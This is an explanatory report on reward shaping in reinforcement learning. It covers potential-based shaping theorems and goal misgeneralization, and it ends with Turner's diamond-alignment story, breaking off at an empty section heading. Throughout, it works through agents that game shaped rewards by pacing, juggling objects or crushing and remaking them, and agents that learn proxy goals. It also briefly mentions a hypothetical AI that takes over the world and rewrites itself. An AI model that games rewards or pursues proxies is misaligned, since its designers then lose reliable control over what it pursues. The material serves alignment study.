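# Which relation to an object a shaped reward teaches an agent to want: being near it, having it, or making it exist

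## Rewards, shaping and three relations to an object

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an untrained program almost never earns one, so designers often add smaller rewards for partial progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can make a hard task learnable, but it leaves unclear what the program has learned to pursue. A robot rewarded for moving towards diamonds might, once trained, seek to be near diamonds, to have them, or to make more of them exist. As long as these aims lead to the same movements, nobody can tell by watching the robot which one it has learned.

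### One robot and its reward

A robot might, for example, have to fetch a diamond in a room divided into squares. The robot is an agent. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. This robot's sensor is a camera, and its actuators are wheels and a gripper. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. After every action the robot receives a reward, a number chosen by the designer, such as 1 when it gets the diamond and 0 at every other step.

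Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The robot therefore does slightly better by taking the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and a diamond on the far side of the room would add nothing to the return.

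An untrained robot moves more or less at random. In a large room it may take a very long time to find the diamond, and until then every policy it tries earns zero reward. So the designer adds a shaping reward F to the task reward r and trains the robot on the total, r + F. For example, F might be 0.1 for each step that brings the robot closer to the diamond. In animal training, "shaping" has a broader meaning: reinforcing successively better approximations to a target behaviour. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that reinforcement learning researchers mostly use the word only when the extra signal and the task's own reward are combined into one number, which is how this report uses it.

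An added reward can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it again and again without trying to win. But *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a bonus of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any score on states, does not change the best policy.

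### Nearness, possession and existence

All three aims concern quantities that an observer can determine from the state of the room, s. D(s) is the number of steps the robot must walk to reach the nearest diamond. The robot is near a diamond when D(s) is at most a threshold k, set here to 1, which means it is on the same square or the next one. Possession is H(s), the number of diamonds the robot holds. Existence is E(s), the number of diamonds in the world, wherever they are and whoever has them.

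Holding a diamond implies being near one, which implies that at least one exists. The reverse isn't true, because a robot can stand beside a diamond it never picks up, and a diamond can exist somewhere the robot will never visit. A robot rewarded for holding diamonds is therefore always near one when it gets the reward, so there is a good chance that it learns to want to be near diamonds.

Wanting to make diamonds exist can mean wanting there to be diamonds or wanting to have caused them. Suppose a machine will make ten diamonds at noon whether or not the robot presses its button first. An agent that cares about E(s) has no reason to press the button, since the count will rise anyway, but one that cares about its own creations will hurry to press it before noon. The two agents also differ if somebody is about to crush an existing diamond. The first will try to prevent it, while the second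 has no reason to, because the number of diamonds it has made will stay the same.

Rewards can be divided in a similar way. An event reward arrives when something happens, such as a pick-up or a creation, while a state reward arrives at every step for as long as a condition holds. *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the difference with a vacuum cleaner. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift, it can maximize its score by cleaning, dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning again. Russell and Norvig suggest awarding one point per clean square per time step instead. Their general rule is that a designer should score the wanted condition of the environment, not the behaviour that seems likely to bring it about.

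The diamond robot has its own version of dumping the dirt. Let it either hold a diamond for good or pick it up and drop it on alternate steps, without end, and let γ = 0.99. The returns are then:

| Behaviour | Event reward: 1 per pick-up | State reward: 1 per step while holding |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the diamond once and keeps it | 1 | 100 |
| Picks up and drops on alternate steps | about 50 | about 50 |

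Both rewards are loosely "for possession", but under the first, juggling the object yields fifty times as much reward as keeping it. State rewards can also misdirect an agent, by encouraging it to stay in a state that the designer meant only as an intermediate step.

### The training room and the test room

In the training room, one diamond lies on the floor above a grinder, which will destroy it after twenty steps unless the robot arrives first. When the robot comes within one step of the diamond, the grinder locks, a mechanical arm places the diamond in the robot's gripper, and the episode (one run of the task) ends with a reward of 1. If the robot arrives in time, it is near a diamond, it holds one, and one exists; otherwise, all three are false. Whichever of these relations the robot pursues, its best policy is to go straight to the diamond, and the designer's reward is a correct reward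 for any of them.

Without the grinder, the diamond would exist whether or not the robot moved, so an agent that cared only about the diamond's existence would have no reason to move. Approaching an object naturally brings an agent near it and usually helps the agent get it. But approaching affects whether the object exists only if someone has set up the world that way, and this by itself makes a reward for approach less likely to teach an agent to care about the object's existence.

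The test room has no grinder and no mechanical arm. A diamond lies two steps to the robot's left. A lever two steps to its right makes ten new diamonds inside a sealed vault, where the robot cannot approach or hold them. The episode lasts four steps, so the robot can reach the diamond or the lever but not both.

| Learned goal | What the robot does | Near a diamond at the end? | Diamonds held | Diamonds in the world |
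|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Stands by the diamond | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Possession | Picks the diamond up | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Existence | Pulls the lever | No | 0 | 11 |

Some of these outcomes are more informative than others because the relations nest. A robot that knows how to use its gripper but leaves the diamond on the floor does not want to possess it. A robot that picks it up might still want only nearness, since holding the diamond keeps it near. To tell which it wants, the experimenter could bolt one diamond to the floor close by and leave a loose one further away. A robot that wants nearness would stop at the first, while one that wants possession would go past it to the loose one. Pulling the lever doesn't show whether a robot wants the diamond to exist or wants to create it, because pulling serves both goals. The experimenter could separate them by adding a timer that pulls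 the lever on the last step regardless, since only a robot that wants to create the diamond itself would still go to the lever.

### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

Suppose the designer wants the robot to have diamonds, but in the test room the robot stands beside one and does nothing. Two quite different histories could have produced this behavior.

In one case, the reward was misspecified. Suppose the designer gave a reward of 0.1 for every step spent next to the diamond and 1 for picking it up, which ended the episode. At γ = 0.99, standing next to the diamond indefinitely earns a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while picking it up immediately earns 1, so the robot learned exactly what the designer rewarded. In principle, anyone could have caught the error during training by watching the robot loiter or by calculating these returns.

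In the other history, the reward was right, as in the training room above, but the robot still learned to want nearness. This is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to optimize once its surroundings change. In its best-known example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, rather than to get the coin. According to the paper, this failure can arise only if training is varied enough to teach real skill and some other objective matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. Skill matters to the definition because a robot that blunders into walls in the test room shows a lack of ability rather than a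 wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term only when the system could do the intended task in the new setting but competently does something else.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together, and with shaped rewards they are not sharply distinct. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for getting the diamond, plus a small bonus for each step towards it. This reward favours the right behaviour in the training room but might favour pacing to and fro in another, so whether it is correct depends on which rooms one has in mind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) meets the same difficulty. Its method assumes that the reward stays reliable in the unusual situations where goals diverge, but the paper concedes that in practice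 the reward may be wrong in those situations.

Their paper also explains most clearly why a test must differ from training. They call a level, or situation, non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against the proxy, however often the agent plays it. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Whether a level is distinguishing can depend on which goal is the true one. If possession is the true goal and nearness is the proxy, the test room is distinguishing, because standing by the diamond is optimal for nearness but worthless for possession. The same room is not distinguishing if the goals are swapped, because a robot that walks straight to the diamond and picks it up also achieves nearness perfectly.

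Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's objective R from its path τ by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of R given τ is proportional to the probability of τ given R times the prior probability of R. Suppose an observer initially gives each of the three relations a probability of one third. In the training room, a straight walk to the diamond is equally probable under all three, so these probabilities are unchanged even after a million episodes. Now suppose the robot stands by the diamond in the test room. For illustration, assume a nearness agent would do this half the time and each of the others one time in twenty, through clumsiness. One such episode raises the probability of nearness from 33% to 83%, and a second raises it to 98%.

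### What it means for a robot to want something

"Want" is shorthand here for a pattern in behaviour across situations and implies nothing about feelings. This usage comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which describes a system as if it had beliefs and goals wherever this helps to predict it. Shah and colleagues build on the stance to define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing that task well, even if the system contains no representation of the goal or desire for it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly defends the stance as a way to describe AI systems precisely while it is uncertain whether they have mental states at all.

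Describing a robot as having a goal starts to be useful when the diamond moves and the robot follows it around obstacles it has not met before. Success in one room is not enough. A robot that had memorized "six steps north" would do perfectly in a training room where the diamond never moved, and describing it as having a goal would add nothing.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) show that an agent's preferences between objects can be measured. They trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score per agent, and the difference between two scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in held-out pairs about 90% of the time, although nothing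 in training had required consistent preferences between objects. The agents therefore had something like stable wants, in the behavioural sense. But because each episode ended when the agent reached an object, the experiment shows only which object an agent goes for, not whether it wants to be near the object or to have it.

Researchers disagree about how much such descriptions tell us. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure of a system and only indicates how well a formal model fits it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) is more sympathetic to the intentional stance, but treats a mathematical definition of "goal" as something still to be found. The objection need not stop us from saying that the diamond robot "wants possession", but this should mean that, over a stated range of rooms, possession predicts its behaviour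 better than nearness, existence or a fixed routine does, and the answer might differ for another range.

Rewarding an agent for one of these relations, particularly approach, may make it likely to want that relation when its designer intended another. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that are rewarded more often, and a reward for approach is designed to be given often. The evidence on this expectation consists of theorems about shaping, a debate that grew out of a 2022 story about training an agent with diamonds, reports of agents that exploited shaped rewards, controlled experiments, training curricula, studies of the insides of trained networks, and results from language models.

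## What shaping theory proves about nearness, possession and creation rewards

Part of the question can be answered exactly, without experiments. Given the room, the reward and the discount factor, one can calculate the best behaviour and whether a shaping reward makes hovering beside a diamond, or remaking the same one repeatedly, earn more reward than doing the task. The central result is the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which holds whether the shaping reward favours being near the diamond, having it or making it exist.

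### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning tasks. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ. The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. In the diamond room, that means the positions of the robot and the diamonds and the contents of the gripper. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

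Suppose the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following shaping reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel one another. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

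The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. Because γ is below 1, the γᵀ term goes to zero as T grows, so the total over an endless run is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

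The same cancellation works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is a policy's expected return after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This holds for every policy, so a policy whose expected return from a given state was 2 below the optimum is still 2 below it with shaping.

The leftover term vanishes only if the potential grows more slowly than γᵀ shrinks, a condition that matters more for counts of diamonds than for distances. Distance in a closed room meets it because it has a maximum, and a count that rises by one diamond per step meets it too. But if the number of diamonds could double at every step, the leftover term at γ = 0.9 would grow like 1.8ᵀ, and using that number as the potential would no longer be safe.

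The theorem also has a converse: if the designer knows nothing about the transitions or the task reward, no other form of shaping reward is safe, because some environment exists in which it changes the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading this as proof that all useful shaping must be potential-based. A different bonus can be harmless in a particular environment, though it isn't guaranteed to be harmless in others.

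### Three bonuses that can beat the task

Let γ = 0.9, and let the robot start one step from a diamond. Stepping onto the diamond collects it, which ends the episode and earns a task reward C.

Suppose the designer pays 1 for each step towards the diamond and nothing for steps away. Collecting at once earns 1 + C. The robot can also step back for nothing, step forward again for 1, and repeat this for ever:

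0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

It therefore collects the diamond only if C exceeds 3.74. With γ = 0.99, which is more common in practice, C would have to exceed 48.7. The same arithmetic explains why a simulated bicycle rode in circles instead of heading for its goal.

A bonus of 1 per step for standing beside an uncollected diamond, like the one that made the robot loiter earlier, is worse. Hovering for ever is worth 10, so it beats taking the diamond for any one-off reward below 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed finishing, whereas a one-time milestone bonus doesn't accumulate but can still change which path is best. If the robot earned its bonus only the first time it stood beside a diamond, it would gain nothing more by hovering, but a detour past a diamond it didn't need might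 still be worthwhile.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each diamond created, in a room where the robot can crush a diamond and press the same carbon into a new one. A robot that immediately makes one diamond and leaves it alone gets a discounted return of 1. A robot that makes a diamond, then keeps crushing and remaking it, creates one every two steps and gets 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26, although the room never holds more than one diamond.

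An agent can exploit a shaped reward if it can undo progress and be rewarded for repeating it, or if the reward continues for as long as the task is unfinished. These problems aren't unique to nearness. With a pick-up bonus, the agent can keep dropping the object and picking it up again, which also yields 5.26. A reward of 1 per step for each existing diamond would reverse the result for creation, because keeping a single diamond would then earn 10 and the crushing cycle only 5.26. In practice, though, an agent can step back from an object in almost any room and loses almost nothing by doing so, while few rooms let it destroy an object and make it again. A plain approach bonus will therefore be exploitable more often than a plain creation bonus.

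### The same targets as potentials

To repair the approach bonus, let Φ be minus the distance to the diamond, and 0 once the robot has collected it. The starting potential is −1. Collecting at once earns 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1 in shaping. If the robot steps back, it earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. One round trip is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and endless round trips are worth 0.19/(1 − 0.9²) = 1. Pacing forever now earns the same shaping reward as collecting at once, so any positive task reward C makes collecting better.

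Under this scheme, each forward step in a cycle earns a reward of 1.1, but the robot cannot raise its total by repeating the cycle. As Bahrpeyma notes, people sometimes say that a cycle earns no shaping reward, which is not quite right.

For possession, let Φ be the number of diamonds the agent holds, starting from none. Picking one up gives a reward of 0.9, and each later step with the diamond in the gripper gives −0.1. After discounting, these penalties add up to −0.9, which cancels the reward for the pick-up. Dropping the diamond one step after the pick-up gives −1, which is also −0.9 after discounting. For existence, let Φ be the number of diamonds in the world. The sums are the same, with creating a diamond in place of picking it up and crushing it in place of dropping it. These sums apply only if the episode continues after the pick-up or creation.

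| Shaping target | Behaviour | Total from a plain bonus | Total from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Collects at once | 1 | 1 |
| Nearness | Paces back and forth | 4.74 | 1 |
| Nearness | Stands still one step away | 0 | 1 |
| Possession | Picks up and keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Possession | Picks up and drops in turn | 5.26 | 0 |
| Existence | Makes one and leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| Existence | Makes and crushes in turn | 5.26 | 0 |

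If three diamonds already lay in the room, the existence potential would give every behaviour a total of −3 instead of 0, so they would all still tie.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot supply an incentive that the task reward lacks. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes this point about goals that end an episode, where the incentive to finish at the goal must come from the original reward. If the designer forgot to reward collecting, a robot with the distance potential would have no reason to prefer collecting to pacing.

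Basing the potential on the wrong relation also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that shaping preserves the ordering of policies however incorrect the potential is, provided that terminal states have potential zero. A designer who wants an agent to make diamonds can therefore use a potential for being near them, though the agent may learn slowly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* recommends a potential close to the task's own optimal value, the highest expected return available from each state. With that potential, the best attainable shaped return is zero from every state, and the agent can tell a good action from a bad one by its immediate reward. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential combined the number already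 collected with an estimate of the steps needed for the whole course. For making diamonds, the corresponding potential would estimate how many the agent can still make, and distance to an existing diamond would help only where it correlated with that number.

### Bonuses that are safe in one room

If the designer does know the environment, the set of harmless rewards is much larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterized it exactly. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R if and only if there is some function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

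E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action under R. E[…] stands for the average over the possible next states s′, and Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward. The condition says that every formerly optimal action must just keep up with Ψ and every other action must fall short, by any amount at all.

The plain approach bonus meets this condition when C = 5. The square next to the diamond is then worth 1 + 5 = 6, and the square behind it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Stepping back from the nearer square yields 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76, which is less than 6, so the bonus does no harm. With C = 3, the two squares are worth 4 and 4.6. Stepping back yields 4.14, which is more than 4, so the condition fails and the robot paces. If the condition holds in a given room, a designer can safely use a crude bonus there, but has to check again when the discount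 factor or the layout changes.

Skalse and colleagues also studied agents that sometimes make mistakes, but choose an action less often the more it loses compared with the best one. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave such agents' behaviour exactly the same: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Trained agents make mistakes too, which is another reason to prefer potential-based shaping. It preserves how much reward each mistake loses, whereas a bonus that is harmless only to a perfect agent preserves just which action is best.

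### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn without changing the optimal policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, first published in 2003, Wiewiora (2011) showed that this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner different starting estimates of its Q-values.

The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best entry for the next state. Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with, for example, all entries at zero. The other receives no shaping reward, but each of its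 entries starts higher by Φ(s).

With the distance potential and α = 0.5, a step from two squares away to one square away that earns no task reward gives the shaped learner 1.1. Its current estimate is 0, so it raises the entry by 0.55. The unshaped learner has entries of −2 and −1 for the two squares. Its error is 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, so it also raises the entry by 0.55. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners always make equal changes if they have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on differences between actions will therefore choose identically from both tables, and the common rules for exploring and exploiting are all of this type.

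On this account, the choice of nearness, possession or existence as the shaping target sets the agent's first guess about which states are promising. That guess affects where the agent goes early on and how soon it finds the task reward. Experience then corrects the estimates, and with enough experience in every state, the agent reaches the same optimum with all three targets.

Learning can still take a very long time. Wiewiora points out that with starting values below the true ones, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first reaches a goal. Müller and Kudenko tested what should have been the ideal case, a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal value as the potential. When they set the table's starting values to 1 or −1, the agent still had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly, though its performance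 took much longer to settle. They recommend adding a constant to the potential to compensate for unsuitable starting values. This leaves preferences between states unchanged but alters the reward for ending an episode.

The equivalence also suggests what happens if training stops early. After a few updates, an agent with the distance potential favours steps that reduce the distance, because the table entries for those steps have risen first. With a possession potential it would favour picking things up, and with an existence potential, making them. Until the task reward has worked its way back through the table, the agent behaves as if it were pursuing the shaping target. If the designer stops training at that point, the choice of target affects the finished policy, and the theorem does not prevent this.

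### Episodes that end

The cancellation works only if the run never ends or the potential is zero at the end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that if an episode stops after N steps with a nonzero potential, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. In the paper's example, one final state has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

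In the four-step test room, such a leftover can make a robot prefer having a diamond to making one. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.5 for pulling the lever that makes diamonds, and the potential is the number of diamonds held. The robot can pull the lever on its third step, for a discounted reward of 0.41. If it instead picks up the nearby diamond and still has it at the end, the leftover is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66, so the robot ignores the lever. Grześ proposes treating the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if a time limit stops it. Holding a diamond at the end then adds nothing, and the robot gets more reward by pulling the lever.

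*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that, in a task that rewards only reaching a goal, this remedy gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, however close they came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes and gives up the guarantee.

A more dangerous side effect appears when the potential is negative and episodes can end in failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids with a line of lava or a wall in the way. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start, and it was zero at the goal and in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earned about 0.5 in shaping for stepping into lava, compared with at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. Dying was never optimal, because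 reaching the goal brought the same shaping total plus the task reward, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. With a seven-by-seven field of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under a potential based on straight-line distance, versus 23% without shaping.

### Neural networks and the discount factor

The same study is the most direct test of the theory's predictions with a neural network. It used 160 runs of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with ten runs per condition and preregistered comparisons. None of the 20 runs with the plain approach bonus, which rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise retreat, learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. With the potential-based version of the same distance signal, most runs learned. On the lava grid, a potential based on the shortest safe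 path raised final success from 76% without shaping to 93%, while one based on straight-line distance did no better than no shaping.

However, some potential-based runs did not match the theory. With a smaller field of view on the wall grid, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned, although every run without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step, even for standing still, because it makes the undiscounted total reward higher for a long failed episode than for a short successful one. They added a constant to the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

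That per-step reward causes problems more generally. With the distance potential, an agent that steps away from a diamond d squares off receives d(1 − γ) − γ, which at γ = 0.9 is positive whenever d is above 9. The agent thus gets a positive reward for retreating from a distant diamond, though it would get a larger one for approaching. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives the reward for some small changes the wrong sign in this way. This can mislead an agent that is still learning, but not one that has worked out the long-run return.

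Engineers sometimes deal with this by leaving the discount out of the shaping reward. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, did so when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, because learning was otherwise unstable. They acknowledge that this sacrifices strict invariance. The size of the sacrifice is easy to calculate, since

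Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping. The remainder rewards the agent for being in a state with high potential, which makes the shaping target worth having for its own sake. If the potential is the number of diamonds held, holding one forever is worth 1 in total, whatever γ is. A task reward much larger than that would probably outweigh it, but a smaller one might not.

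Their study compared two ways of using the same three shaping terms, which encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for being in the preferred state, and the potential version rewarded it for improvement. Over ten runs each, the potential version learned only slightly faster. Its larger benefit was robustness to the weights of the terms. When the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance on the main task hardly changed with potentials, whereas heavily weighted direct rewards made the robot satisfy the shaping terms at the expense of running. At normal weights the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards and 0.639 metres with potentials. The 0.60-metre target was only meant as a hint, and a robot trained with potentials was freer to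 depart from it. This is good practical evidence that a plain state reward pulls the final behaviour towards the shaping target, and that the potential form reduces this effect even when its guarantee holds only approximately.

Other recent results show that a network can miss the optimum even with a sound potential. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the exact optimal value as the potential in a trading game whose best policy can be derived from equations. Across five pairs of PPO runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and did not reliably lead to the known best policy. In a grid task in *RECREG* (2026), one form of potential-based shaping made learning less stable and led one algorithm to a worse policy and another to a safe policy that earned nothing. Both experiments are small, but a changed optimum can't explain either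 result.

A shaped reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still sharply reduce how often agents succeed. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives the starkest example. Its agents had to discover an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent them back to the start. Six types of network succeeded in 6% to 20% of episodes, but adding a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step reduced success to zero for all six. A tiny bonus for re-entering familiar squares reduced it to between 1% and 7%. Neither reward changed the optimal policy, and neither was potential-based. Both belong to a wider class, described by Skalse and colleagues, of rewards that preserve the optimal policy in one environment.

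Designers can also change the potential during training, such as from nearness to possession. Bahrpeyma explains that for the cancellation to hold, the reward for each step must subtract the potential in force when the agent left the old state and add the discounted potential in force when it reached the new one. Many systems store and reuse old experiences, and they lose the guarantee if they update only one of the two terms. Extensions of the theorem are easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, describes a 2022 finding that an earlier potential-based method could alter the optimal policy after all.

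### From the training room to a new one

Even with a perfect optimizer and a perfect potential, the theorem doesn't settle which relation to the object the agent learns to want, because it concerns only optimal behaviour in the training environment. In the training room with the grinder, walking straight to the diamond stays optimal when any valid potential is added, so the theorem is equally consistent with a robot that learned to pursue nearness and one that learned to pursue possession.

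Skalse and colleagues proved that, given a reward and two environments, one can construct a second reward that gives every action the same average as the original in the first environment. In the second environment, the new reward can have any average for each action whose possible outcomes differ between the two environments. In the diamond room, for example, the mechanical arm prevents the robot from ever finishing a training episode beside a diamond with its gripper empty. Two rewards that differ only in how they score this outcome will therefore produce identical training, but they favour different behaviour in a room without the arm.

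Wiewiora's result has the same gap. If all the entries in a Q-learning table start equal, the entries for a room the agent has never entered stay equal, so the shaping target creates no preference among the actions there. A neural network does give some actions in an unfamiliar room higher estimates than others, because it generalizes from the rooms the agent has seen, and the theorems don't cover this generalization.

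The target could matter in at least one way. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, a critic trained on shaped rewards must estimate the return minus the potential. With a distance potential, that is the return plus the distance to the diamond. With a possession potential, it is the return minus the number of diamonds held. The two networks have the same optimal policy to learn, but they predict different quantities and gather different experience during training. We can't deduce from the invariance of the optimal policy whether these differences would lead one robot to stop beside the diamond in a new room and the other to pick it up.

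## The diamond debate: would rewarding approach teach an agent to produce?

The shaping theorems don't settle how a trained network generalizes to a room it has never seen. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, explored this question in his October 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which describes how engineers might reward an AI for going near diamonds and end up with one that makes enormous numbers of them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an AI trained this way would mostly want to be near diamonds. Neither ran an experiment, but several of their arguments are precise enough to test with simple algebra.

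Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values but still test whether a training method can point an AI at a chosen target. He says he made up many of the details, and he offers the story as a template that sensible design choices could make work, not as a forecast. He counts the training as a success if the AI makes lots of diamonds, even if it doesn't make as many as possible, and even if it takes over the world and kills everyone.

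### The training story

The story rests on shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of shards. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and pulls towards a particular kind of outcome. In symbols, the policy might be

π(o) = softmax(a₁(o)b₁(o) + a₂(o)b₂(o) + …)

where o is what the agent observes, aᵢ(o) is how active shard i is in that situation, and bᵢ(o) lists how strongly the shard favours each possible action. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities. A diamond shard might have no effect during a game of chess and decide almost everything once a diamond comes into view.

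Before it receives any reward, a large network learns to predict images, text and other data, and then to imitate recorded human behaviour, including people walking up to diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage, it can move a robot body around and has an internal concept of "diamond".

The engineers then reward the robot for going near diamonds. It sometimes walks up to one because of what it has imitated, and earns the reward. Turner expects this to strengthen something like "if diamond seen, move towards it", since the network already has both halves of the rule and only needs to connect them. To keep the robot from learning "go to shiny objects" instead, the engineers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white stone and penalize the robot for approaching. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. He also mentions putting a "diamond"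 label under the real one so that the network's diamond concept responds more strongly.

These trials test which object the robot goes to, but not which relation to that object it wants. In every trial, a robot that wants to be near diamonds and one that wants to have them should both walk to the diamond and ignore the chairs.

The engineers next train the robot on lotteries, in which it chooses between two guaranteed diamonds and a 50% chance of five. They penalize it for taking the guaranteed diamonds and reward it for gambling. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so Turner expects this to push the robot towards wanting more diamonds. Meanwhile, the tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, and each ends with the robot near a diamond, receiving a reward. Other shards also form, but diamonds are present at every reward,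 so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most.

Turner predicts that the agent will have four diamond shards. One for acquiring diamonds is active in most situations, one for being near them when the agent can easily bring some close, one for seeing them when they are nearby, and one for producing them when it has the materials and technology. He also predicts shards for power, reward, games and human approval. The diamond shards can conflict. For example, the agent might go to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 remote ones. Turner expects a sufficiently self-aware AI to rewrite itself to avoid this, since acquiring the remote diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones later would satisfy both shards.

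### Wentworth's objections and Turner's replies

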